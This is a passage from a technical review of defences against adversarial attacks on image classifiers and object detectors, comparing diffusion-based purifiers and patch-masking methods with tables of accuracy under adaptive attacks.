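Guidance raised robust accuracy against grey-box attacks from 88.74% to 90.10%. GDMP scored just under 80% against BPDA. With exact gradients, *ADBM* measured GDMP at 22.07%, close to the 24.06% that Lee and Kim had found with a shortened purifier. DiffPure scored 42.2% in the same test, about 20 points higher than GDMP, and its clean accuracy was only 0.7 points lower. A plausible explanation from *NADD* is that the guidance pulls the output so close to the attacked image that it restores the perturbation.

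### Steering with the classifier

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, steer with the classifier's confidence instead. Their purifier, COUP, adds no forward noise and starts denoising the input directly. In the reverse equation, it replaces the score with

s_θ(x, t) + λ∇ₓ log max_y p(y | x),

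where p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for label y. The added term moves the image towards greater confidence in whichever label currently leads. This keeps it away from the boundary between two labels, where the random noise in the denoising could push it across. The best results came from λ = 1, which gives the classifier and the diffusion model equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the idea with two overlapping classes of single numbers, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. They ran the denoising 100,000 times from a starting value of 0.2 and counted how often the number changed class by crossing zero. Guidance generally reduced the crossings when the classifier was reliable, but it could do harm when the classifier was very noisy. The guidance weight also needed careful tuning.

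The classifier is unreliable on attacked images because its leading label may come from the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that guidance quickly raised confidence in the correct label in a case study of 14 attacked images. But they designed those perturbations against the unguided version of the purifier, so the case study does not show how well guidance works when the attacker plans for it.

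On CIFAR-10, COUP reached 90.04% clean accuracy and 73.05% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 89.02% and 70.64% for DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues computed the attack gradients with the adjoint method. Attacks with better gradients later lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to the forties, and COUP's could fall just as far. COUP's lead in robust accuracy is also only about 12 of the 512 images. The one-point gain in clean accuracy is more credible because it does not depend on the attack.

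### A separate noise level for each image

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise, set by t*, to every input, although less noise would be better for clean images. Sample-specific score-aware noise injection (SSNI) instead sets the noise level for each input. It uses a pretrained score network to estimate how far the input is from typical clean images. Inputs with longer score vectors, which tend to be further away, receive more noise.

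The figures for DiffPure roughly indicate how much such a method could gain. A perfect selector that gave clean images 100 steps and attacked images 150 would combine 92.38% clean accuracy with 49.02% robust accuracy. But an attacker who knows the rule can look for a perturbation that both misleads the classifier and keeps the score's norm small. If every attacked image then got only 100 steps, robust accuracy would fall back to 42.16%. A convincing test of SSNI therefore needs an attack that also targets the choice of noise level.

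### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise added to clean images, and it assumes that noisy attacked images are similar enough for this to work. *ADBM*, the adversarial diffusion bridge model, drops that assumption and fine-tunes the diffusion model to recover the clean image from a noisy attacked one.

In training, the developers know both the clean image x and the perturbation δ. They give the network an image whose share of the perturbation shrinks as the noise does:

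x_d(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + k(t) · δ, with k(t) = α(t*)(1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))].

At t = t*, this is exactly the noisy attacked image that the purifier will receive in use. For t* = 0.1, k falls from 0.947 at the start of denoising to 0.26 halfway through and to 0 at the end. An ordinary diffusion model learns to output the noise ε, whereas this one learns to output

ε + [α(t*)√(1 − α(t)) / ((1 − α(t*))√α(t))] · δ,

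so it removes some of the perturbation along with the noise. The second term is small. At the start of denoising it adds at most 0.18 to any value of a target in which the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

To find the perturbations, the developers ran three PGD steps against the classifier's output on the denoised image, leaving the classifier unchanged. They drew the time and noise once per training step and held them fixed during the search to avoid averaging over many draws. When they did not fix the time and noise, or left the classifier out of the search, the average robust accuracy over three kinds of attack fell from 53.5% to about 50%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

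The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all changes to pixel values to 12, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. *Purify++* is a purifier with a different diffusion model and sampler.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ1 (12) | ℓ2 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 93.16% | 22.07% | 28.71% | 35.74% |
| *Purify++* | 92.18% | 43.75% | 39.84% | 55.47% |
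| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| *ADBM* | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

*ADBM* trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations but also improved on DiffPure for the other two budgets. The uncertainties are about two points, so the ℓ2 gain of 2.5 points is much less certain than the other two gains. The ℓ∞ gain was larger on SVHN, where robust accuracy rose from 39.7% to 47.9%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it rose only from 22.2% to 25.2%. An adversarially trained classifier with the same clean accuracy reached 50.3%, about twice as high.

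The purifier was trained against one classifier and then tested with two others. It kept nearly all of its advantage over DiffPure with a smaller network from the same family as the original, and about two-thirds of it with a transformer.

The paper also proves that if the training loss is at most d, the average squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times d, so a loss of zero would mean perfect purification. But the loss can't reach zero when several clean images could have led to the same noisy one, because no network can then determine exactly which noise was added. An attacker may also find perturbations that differ from those used in training.

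### Much more noise, with a correction

*NADD* adds far more noise than DiffPure and then corrects the denoising so that the image does not drift away. While the noise is high, each step combines an ordinary denoising step with a target near the input:

new image = (1 − w) · (result of the denoising step) + w · (input + u).

The displacement u has a random direction and a length between κ_min and κ_max, so the target lies in a ring around the input. The lower limit is meant to avoid GDMP's problem of returning too close to the attacked image, and the upper limit is meant to preserve the content. The weight w shrinks as denoising proceeds and drops to zero below a set noise level, so the last steps are ordinary denoising. The sampler also raises the noise level by up to 41% before a denoising step, which gives the model more chances to remove the perturbation.

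The ring alone probably does little to stop an attack. The target still contains the whole perturbation, and moving an image in a random direction hardly affects a classifier, as the linear example at the start showed. Most of the cleaning must come from the noise and from the final steps without correction. A theorem in the paper bounds the image's distance from the input, but the lower bound is very weak. For 38 steps, it guarantees only about a 0.5% probability that the image is at least κ_min away when the correction stops.

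On ImageNet, *NADD* reports a robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best result it lists. Its sampler takes few enough steps for the attack to use exact gradients, which makes this a better test than COUP and GDMP received from their own developers. But AutoAttack is a poor test of random purifiers even with exact gradients. When *ADBM* ran AutoAttack and PGD on DiffPure with full gradients and 20 draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. *NADD* also took the scores of competing purifiers from their own papers, which computed gradients in other ways, so its two-point lead is uncertain.

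### How many denoising steps does a purifier need?

Early purifiers took many steps because they used samplers from image generation. Each step treats the score as roughly constant, which is accurate only when steps are short. DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet, and GDMP takes 144, in four rounds of 36. Wang and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics card to evaluate the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 1.8 seconds per image, and acknowledged that their method was too slow.

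*ADBM* tests how few steps DiffPure can work with. It compares DDPM, the sampler closest to the original, with DDIM, which adds no new noise during denoising. The times are for one image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

| Denoising steps | Seconds per image | Clean: DDPM | Clean: DDIM | Robust: DDPM | Robust: DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.420 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |
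| 10 | – | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 0.248 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 2 | 0.099 | 29.10% | 91.79% | – | 41.02% |
| 1 | 0.060 | 17.58% | 91.80% | – | 41.41% |

With DDPM, clean accuracy drops sharply when there are few steps, probably because each long step adds a lot of noise and too few steps remain to remove it. With DDIM, a single step is about 74 times faster than the original 100, and it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points with no measurable loss of robustness. Even so, at 0.060 seconds per image, this card can process only about 17 images of 32 × 32 pixels per second, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

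Some techniques that improve image generation help purification much less. *Purify++* compares a simple sampler with Heun's method, which runs the network twice per step to correct for changes in the score. With 25 steps, Heun's method improved the FID of generated images from 22.4 to 3.7 (lower is better), but robust accuracy under a grey-box attack rose only from 88.04% to 88.07%. The paper suggests that purification is easier because it starts from a slightly noisy picture, so errors have less chance to accumulate. *Purify++* could therefore cut the number of network runs from 120 to 16 and lose about one percentage point each of clean and robust accuracy.

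*Purify++* also makes the amount of randomness in the denoising adjustable. For DiffPure's noise process, its formula gives

dx = −½ β(t) [x + (1 + λ²) s_θ(x, t)] dt + λ√β(t) dw.

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary reverse equation, and setting λ = 0 adds no new noise during denoising. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 90.51% at λ = 0 to a peak of 93.36% at λ = 0.75, while clean accuracy fell by 0.11 points. Random sampling goes further by drawing fresh noise at every step, whereas DDIM reuses its estimate of the original noise. Either change may help simply because the attacker can't predict the noise.

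The third change in *Purify++* is to use a diffusion model that adds noise without shrinking the image. The paper supports this with a theorem that two similar images become indistinguishable sooner under DiffPure's process. The theorem does not establish an advantage, because "sooner" refers to the time t, and designers can choose how quickly noise grows with t. At the same ratio of noise to image, both processes preserve the same information.

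In its own adaptive test, which used BPDA, *Purify++* scored 83.33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.40% for DiffPure under BPDA. With exact gradients, *Purify++* scored 43.75% against ℓ∞ attacks, which was within the margin of error of DiffPure's score. It did worse than DiffPure against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so the reason to prefer it is its speed.

### Purifying in one step

A single DDIM step outputs an estimate of the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one. Suppose a pixel was equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). The average is a grey of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A sampler that picks black or white at random has an average squared error of 0.5, but it always outputs a value the clean pixel could have had. One-step purification can therefore have good pixel fidelity and still produce blurry pictures. Judging by the table, the blur does little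 harm to CIFAR-10 classification.

Distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce in one step what the original model produces in many, can make one-step results sharper. A distilled purifier is no faster than one DDIM step through a network of the same size, so its advantage is detail, which matters more for large photographs than for CIFAR-10 images. Because the second network learns to copy the slow purifier, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more robust. The low-frequency attack, for example, defeated both one-step and multi-step purifiers.

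The bridge model also works in one step. *ADBM* scored 91.5% clean and 45.7% robust accuracy with one step, compared with 91.9% and 47.7% with five. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 43.0% with one step and 42.2% with five, so the bridge model's lead fell from 5.5 points with five steps to 2.7 with one. Averaged over the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the lead shrank less, from 4.4 points to 3.5.

A faster purifier also takes less compute to attack. Against the original DiffPure, the exact-gradient attack runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image (200 attack steps × 20 draws × 100 denoising steps). With one denoising step, it needs only 4,000 runs. The defender loses little if the slow purifier was never much more robust, but can no longer count on the compute required to deter attackers.

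Running times from different papers are hard to compare. *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100, a data-centre processor much faster than the card used in *ADBM*'s tests. The paper reports a 47-fold speed-up over a method by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times, although its timings give about 43. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds in the same comparison, about four times as long as *NADD*.

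### What makes a comparison fair?

Purifiers should have the same clean accuracy when their robustness is compared, because otherwise one can look better only because it uses more noise. In the table of denoising steps, DDPM with 100 steps seems about 4.6 points more robust than DDIM, but its clean accuracy is three points lower. DDIM with five denoising steps and slightly more forward noise would match DDPM's clean accuracy of 90.49%. Interpolating between the results for 120 and 130 forward steps puts its robust accuracy at about 46%, as good as DDPM's, with a twentieth of the network runs.

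*ADBM* keeps its advantage over DiffPure under the same check. DiffPure needs 130 forward steps to reach a robust accuracy of 47.85%, at which point its clean accuracy is 89.84%. ADBM has almost the same robust accuracy, 47.7%, and a clean accuracy of 91.9%, about two points higher. At equal clean accuracy, ADBM's robust accuracy is about five points higher.

Both purifiers must also be tested against the same attack, and it must be strong enough for each, which BPDA was not for GDMP. One way to check an attack's strength is to see whether running it longer changes the result. *ADBM* separately doubled the number of attack steps and the number of draws against DiffPure, and robust accuracy stayed within half a point of 45.83% in both cases, so the attack was probably already about as strong as that method could make it.

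The number of random draws matters for the defender too. A purifier that takes a vote over eight runs should be compared with purifiers that can also vote, ideally within the same total time. The original DiffPure takes 4.42 seconds per image, which is enough time for about 73 one-step purifications.

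## How do masking and inpainting remove an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch changes a small part of an image by as much as the attacker likes, so noise that would hide a small perturbation can leave a patch clearly visible. At DiffPure's ImageNet setting, t* = 0.15, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The forward stage reduces that change only to 1.77, nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise.

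However, the attacker can't change anything outside the patch. If a patch covers 5% of a photograph, the other 95% is intact and often shows enough of the subject to identify it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a common type of defence that relies on this. It has four steps:

1. Locate the patch.
2. Mask the pixels that seem to belong to it.
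3. Fill the masked area, either with a plain colour or by inpainting.
4. Pass the result to the unchanged classifier or object detector.

If M is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

(1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ r,

where r is the replacement content. A correct mask removes the patch completely, however extreme its pixel values are. A wrong mask leaves some of the patch in place or deletes part of the real scene.

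### Whole-image purification against patches

Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, first tried to remove patches with DiffPure. The patch remained at noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5, and the image lost its overall structure at 0.7 and 0.9. They then ran an adaptive attack on 512 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. With DiffPure, accuracy was 65.2% on the clean images and 10.5% on the patched ones.

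DiffPure did much better against patches that weren't designed to defeat it. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues used patches that reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a more recent classifier, from 83.9% to 4.7%. DiffPure restored it to 74.3%, and JPEG compression restored it to 74.9%. Ordinary processing can evidently disrupt a patch that wasn't designed to survive it, so the main reason to locate patches is to stop attackers who plan for the defence.

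### Training a network to find patches

A defender can train a network to recognise patches directly. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) did this in *Segment and Complete* to protect object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Their defence, SAC, starts with a segmenter, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. They trained it on 50,000 images containing patches of 100 × 100 pixels, which covered about 4% of each image. They then trained it further on patches designed to evade detection by the segmenter.

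The segmenter may still miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. Suppose the patch is a square s pixels wide. SAC compares the segmenter's mask with every square of that size in the image and counts the pixels where the two differ. If the count is at most γs², the final mask includes the whole square. With s = 100 and γ = 0.1, the segmenter can get 1,000 pixels wrong and the final mask will still cover the entire patch.

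When the patch size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes and raises γ from 0.1 until at least one square qualifies. This weakens the guarantee, because the search can stop at a smaller or misplaced square before γ is high enough to include the real patch. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many errors an attacker can cause the segmenter to make.

Liu, Levine and colleagues tested SAC with the Faster R-CNN detector on 1,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The table gives results for patches of 100 × 100 pixels in random positions. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) is an older defence that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

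| Defence | Clean mAP | mAP, attack on the detector only | mAP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

SAC did not measurably reduce performance on clean images, and its score fell by only one point when the attacker also targeted the segmenter and the shape completion. Results were similar on xView, a dataset of overhead images. Patches of 75 × 75 pixels reduced mAP from 27.2 to 7.1 without a defence. With SAC, mAP was 23.0 under an adaptive attack.

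### Measuring entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. For a small window of the image, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of a single colour has an entropy of 0, and one in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. In their samples, the average entropy of patches was about 30% higher than that of crops from natural photographs. They suggest that this is because an attacker has to pack a lot of information into a small area.

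Jedi slides a window over the image to make a map of local entropy. It keeps the areas above a threshold,

μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the defence is and w₂ adjusts for the current image. Object edges also have high entropy, but they tend to produce scattered fragments, which Jedi discards. A small network then completes the remaining areas into the likely shape of a patch. Finally, Jedi fills the mask from its border inwards with weighted averages of nearby pixels. None of this uses the classifier.

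Researchers often score a mask by its intersection over union (IoU) with the patch, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Jedi's masks had an IoU above 0.5 for 87.20% of patches on ImageNet, compared with 44.50% for LGS. This threshold is lenient, since a mask that covers just over half the patch and nothing else would pass.

| Dataset and task | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, Jedi |
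|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classification (accuracy) | 74.10% | 39.26% | 64.34% |
| Pascal VOC 07, classification (accuracy) | 72.17% | 26.94% | 66.40% |
| CASIA, detection indoors (average precision) | 91.47% | 39.60% | 88.21% |
| INRIA, detection outdoors (average precision) | 53.22% | 12.17% | 28.03% |

Jedi recovered nearly all the lost precision indoors but less than half of it outdoors, where foliage and busy streets also have high entropy.

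Some attackers use a generative model to make patches that look like ordinary objects. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi handled these about as well as other patches, and they take this as evidence that any effective patch needs high entropy. But on INRIA, Jedi's localisation result for these patches was only 38.80%, compared with 73.11% for LGS. The range they give in their conclusion, 85.3% to 93.5%, excludes this result.

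### Using a diffusion model to find the patch

DiffPure could not remove patches, but its failure suggested a way to find them. Kang, Dong and colleagues noticed that at a noise level of about 0.5, a diffusion model restored the background well but changed the patch differently each time. They suggest that the model has learned what real photographs look like and can't accurately reconstruct a pattern so unlike them. A follow-up, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), calls this effect adversarial anomaly perception.

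DIFFender uses a diffusion model that takes text prompts. It adds noise to the image and denoises it twice, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with no text. Each denoising takes a single step, because a blurry result is enough to find the patch. DIFFender subtracts one result from the other, averages the difference over three repetitions and marks the pixels where the difference is large. It then smooths and slightly enlarges this mask, and the same diffusion model fills in the masked area. The inpainting is slower and runs only when DIFFender finds a patch.

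Kang, Dong and colleagues also replaced the words in DIFFender's prompts with lists of numbers, which they tuned on eight images attacked with AdvP. For Inception-v3, tuning raised robust accuracy against AdvP from 77.9% to 88.3%, but accuracy against a different attack, LaVAN, rose only from 68.2% to 71.9%. DIFFender therefore needs few attacked images for tuning, but tuning helps more when those images contain the same kind of patch that DIFFender will later have to remove.

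DiffPAD needs neither prompts nor tuning of the diffusion model. It works as follows.

1. Shrink the attacked image, which removes fine detail from the patch.
2. Use a diffusion model to restore the image to full resolution, guided by the small version.
3. Subtract the restored image from the attacked one. The differences tend to be largest inside the patch.
4. Mark the differences above a threshold τ and count the marked pixels to estimate the patch's area.
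5. Mark the differences again with a fixed threshold, slide a square of the estimated area over the image, and choose the position that contains the most marked pixels.
6. Mask that square in the original image.
7. Inpaint it with the same diffusion model, guided by the pixels outside the mask.

The fourth step depends on choosing τ well. If it is too low, the count includes ordinary restoration errors in the background, and if it is too high, the count misses part of the patch. Fu and colleagues set

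τ = μ · (mean squared restoration error) + ν,

with constants μ and ν that they chose from experiments. They tried patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, two attacks and two classifiers. For each image, they searched for the threshold that gave the best estimate of the patch's area. The best thresholds lay close to a straight line when plotted against the restoration error.

They also offer a theorem, which bounds the restoration error by

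‖x̂ − x_adv‖ ≤ 2ε|A| + γC_ε + √(e^γ − 1) · C.

Here x̂ is the restored image, |A| is the patch's area, ε limits the size of the change and γ is the accumulated β. The bound grows linearly with the area, but it is far too loose to explain the experimental results. With the noise schedule described earlier, the last term alone is about 95,000 for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, more than 100 times the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

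A larger patch produces a larger error over the whole image because the error is higher inside the patch than outside it. If the average squared error is 0.20 inside the patch and 0.01 outside it, the average over the whole image is 0.0157 for a patch that covers 3% of the area, 0.0195 for 5% and 0.0233 for 7%, so the error rises linearly with patch area. The slope would be lower if the diffusion model restored the patch more accurately, so an attacker could try to mislead the size estimate by making the patch easier to restore.

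In Fu and colleagues' tests, the average intersection over union (IoU) between the mask and the patch was between 80% and 87% for all three patch sizes. A mask of the right size with an IoU of 83% covers about 91% of the patch. The method assumes a single patch that fits inside a square, and Fu and colleagues say it may not suit irregular shapes such as adversarial glasses. It is also too slow for many real-time uses because it runs the diffusion process twice for each image.

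### Hiding the most influential pixels

A defence can also locate a patch by its effect on the classifier. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing method, CRAFT, to break down the classifier's internal activity into recurring patterns, or concepts. For each class, CRAFT analyses a set of reference images and ranks the concepts by how much they affect the prediction. For a new image, the defence takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class, finds the 5% of pixels that activate each one most strongly, and blurs them. If an attack has succeeded, the classifier has predicted the wrong class, so the patch should be among the pixels that support that prediction.

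Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 classifier on Imagenette, which has only ten of ImageNet's classes. Clean accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 99.8% without the defence. Robust accuracy was 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. PatchCleanser, a defence with provable guarantees, scored between 90.3% and 92.2%, although they ran it with three masks instead of its usual six.

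The method does not require the patch's size as an input, but its settings limit how much of the image it can cover. With two concepts at 5% each, it can blur at most 10% of the image. When Mehrotra and colleagues reduced the share to 1% per concept, robust accuracy against the largest patches fell to 52.1%, as expected, since the blur could cover at most 2% of the image and these patches cover 3%. At 10% per concept, robust accuracy against those patches was 97.9%, but clean accuracy fell to about 95.5%. The defence blurs these areas in every image, so it also loses some accuracy on images without a patch.

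Mehrotra and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker might design a patch that activates different concepts. *Jujutsu* (2021), which locates patches with a map of the pixels that most affect the prediction, had already noted that attackers can manipulate such maps.

### Blanking or inpainting?

The simplest way to fill a masked region is to make it black, as SAC does. Kang, Dong and colleagues compared this with inpainting, using DIFFender's masks for both.

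| Classifier and filling | Clean accuracy | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, black | 86.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% |
| Inception-v3, inpainted | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| Swin-S, black | 88.7% | 92.2% | 81.8% |
| Swin-S, inpainted | 93.8% | 94.5% | 85.9% |

Inpainting raised clean accuracy by about five points with both classifiers. Any mask on a clean image is a mistake, and inpainting can often repair it because what was there can be inferred from the surrounding image. On attacked images, inpainting raised accuracy by two to five points. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with DiffPAD's masks. Inpainting raised robust accuracy by about two points with ConvNeXt, but it lowered the Swin-V2 classifier's accuracy under LaVAN from 82.1% to 81.4%.

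A classifier can do well even when the repaired image is further from the original than the attacked image was. Fu and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when pixel values are closer to those of the clean image. For AdvP patches made against ConvNeXt, PSNR was 21.25 decibels with the patch in place, 26.38 after DiffPAD and 19.63 after SAC blacked out the patch. ConvNeXt still classified 79.8% of SAC's images correctly.

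Masking a patch with a black square can cause an object detector to make new mistakes. Liu, Levine and colleagues found that their detector sometimes labelled the square as a television, and black squares can also resemble traffic lights and suitcases. They suggest training the detector on images with random black squares. Inpainting would avoid the black square, but it can misrepresent the scene. If a patch completely covers a pedestrian, the image contains no information about the pedestrian, and the most plausible filling may be empty pavement, which would leave no sign that anything was missing.

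The filling can also contain details that were never there. When Fu and colleagues inpainted an attacked face twice, they got two different results. The classifier identified the person correctly both times, but the two fillings could not both match the hidden part of the face. Reporting the mask along with the repaired image may therefore be safer, because later systems can then treat the filled part as a guess. Liu, Levine and colleagues also point out that a mask can serve as an attack alert.

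### Attacks on the locator

An attacker who knows about the defence needs a patch that both fools the model and escapes the mask. Under such an adaptive attack on COCO, SAC's segmenter alone raised the detector's mAP only from 14.4 to 18.7. Training the segmenter on patches designed to evade it raised the mAP to 40.5, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0.

Tarchoun and colleagues tried to evade Jedi with low-entropy patches. They regularly paused the attack to merge similar colours in the patch until its entropy fell below a limit. These patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate against the undefended classifier fell from 64% to 8%. This is weak evidence that low-entropy patches can't work, because merging colours is a crude way to reduce entropy and a better search might keep the patch more effective.

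Kang, Dong and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several defences with Inception-v3. The table also includes the DiffPAD result from Fu and colleagues' own tests.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| DiffPAD | 94.1% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

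Jedi's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Kang, Dong and colleagues suggest that Jedi's mask-completion network had learned one style of patch and did not generalise to the LaVAN attack.

The scores for the two diffusion-based defences are probably too high, because the attacks used BPDA, and tests with BPDA greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness to small perturbations. DIFFender's accuracy with Swin-S was 94.5% under attack and 93.8% on clean images, so the attack had essentially no effect. The attack on DIFFender did approximate the gradient through the step that produces the mask. Fu and colleagues' attack on DiffPAD treated the defence's output as the clean image, so it had no gradient for moving or shrinking the mask. DiffPAD's 16-point lead under LaVAN could come from better masks, as Fu and colleagues suggest, or from a weaker attack.

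Natural-looking stickers were harder for DIFFender to counter than optimised patterns. The RHDE attack uses realistic stickers and searches only for the best place to put them. It reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 39.8%, and DIFFender restored it only to 53.5%. DIFFender raised Swin-S's accuracy under the same attack from 51.6% to 70.3%. A defence has to recognise that a cartoon sticker is out of place, because its pattern is not unusual in itself.

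Several patches in one image create a different problem. With two patches of 50 × 50 pixels, DiffPAD might estimate their combined area correctly but then place a single square of about 71 × 71 pixels. If the patches are far apart, the square can cover only one of them. Liu, Levine and colleagues also used one patch per image in their digital tests. *SpaNN* (2025) addresses multiple patches by trying a range of thresholds instead of relying on one. *Saliuitl* (2025) also criticises defences that use a fixed threshold for entropy or another signal, since no single value may suit every image and attack.

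### Printed patches and clothing

A camera may capture a printed patch at an angle, in poor light or slightly out of focus. These conditions can make the patch harder to find but can also weaken the attack.

Kang, Dong and colleagues put printed patches on objects from ten common ImageNet categories, filmed the objects, and measured Inception-v3's accuracy on 256 frames for each condition.

| Condition | No defence | DIFFender |
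|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 28.9% | 80.9% |
| Turned 15° to the side | 34.8% | 76.6% |
| Turned 30° to the side | 41.8% | 77.7% |
| Tilted 15° up or down | 36.7% | 75.4% |
| Changed distance | 35.9% | 73.8% |

The patches worked best from straight ahead, and DIFFender more than doubled accuracy from that angle. It also helped in every other condition, though accuracy with the defence was a few points lower than from straight ahead. The frames show only ten objects, so the results are less certain than they would be with 256 independent photographs.

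Liu, Levine and colleagues tested SAC on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They trained the segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. An attack counted as successful if the detector saw the attacker's chosen object at the patch's location. SAC reduced the success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (three photographs). Most of the attacks failed even without a defence because other researchers had designed the patches for different detectors. The test shows that SAC can find some printed patches it was not trained on, but not that it can stop a strong attack in the physical world.

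An adversarial pattern on clothing can cover a whole garment instead of one compact area, and a mask large enough to remove it would also hide most of the person the detector is supposed to find. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in the physical world.

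## Does masking help when the perturbation covers the whole image?

A mask can separate a patch from the intact pixels around it, but a small perturbation usually changes almost every pixel, so there is no intact region to separate. Some defenses still use masks to select the regions the classifier relies on most, and clean only those. Others hide small tiles of the image and rebuild each one from its surroundings, which discards any perturbation in the tile.

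Researchers often call such methods "semantic", meaning that they use information about what the picture shows. That information can come from an attention map, which marks where a classifier responds most strongly, or from segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. It can also come from a model of relations among tiles, which learns which parts of a picture help predict the others, but none of these three sources detects the perturbation itself.

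### Strong noise where the classifier looks

In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that no single noise level suits a whole image, so their purifier uses two.

1. Run the attacked image through the classifier once, and record the activations (the outputs of the network's units) at the end of each block of layers.
2. Combine each block's activations A₁, A₂, … into one value per position, (Σᵢ |Aᵢ|^p)^{1/p}. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and normalise it.
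3. Mark the positions where the value exceeds a threshold τ. The mask M contains every position marked for at least one block.
4. Add strong noise inside the mask and weak noise outside it. On ImageNet, the noise levels are 0.4 and 0.2.
5. Denoise only the masked region until its noise level also reaches 0.2.
6. Denoise the whole image from 0.2 to 0.
7. Repeat the procedure and average the classifier's outputs over the purified copies.

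Under the noise schedule described earlier, a level of 0.2 gives the image a weight of 0.81 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.58. At 0.4, the values are 0.44 and 0.90, which leaves little more than broad structure inside the mask.

The fifth step adapts a method for inpainting. At each noise level t, the purifier combines the partly denoised region with a newly noised copy of the input:

x(t) = M ⊙ x_denoised(t) + (1 − M) ⊙ [√α(t) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t)) · ε].

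(The printed version of this formula swaps M and 1 − M, which contradicts the description in the text.) The diffusion model therefore always receives an image with the same amount of noise everywhere, as in its training, and it can use the surroundings to restore the masked region. That region starts from a noisy version of the input rather than a blank patch.

In early trials, the restored regions matched the surrounding texture but showed the wrong content. An existing remedy is to add a little noise and remove it, about 20 times per step. Pei and colleagues instead added a larger amount of noise once and removed it in a single DDIM step. For one CIFAR-10 image, this cut the time from 64 seconds to 7 and memory use from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes, making it practical to compute gradients for an attack.

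### Results on classifiers

Pei and colleagues attacked their purifier with PGD. They averaged gradients over 20 random draws and computed them through a shortened purifier, as Lee and Kim had proposed. The table gives their results for a 20-step attack on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

| Purifier | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
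| DiffPure | 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| DiffPure | 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 0.4 inside the mask, 0.2 outside | 74.51% | 60.06% |

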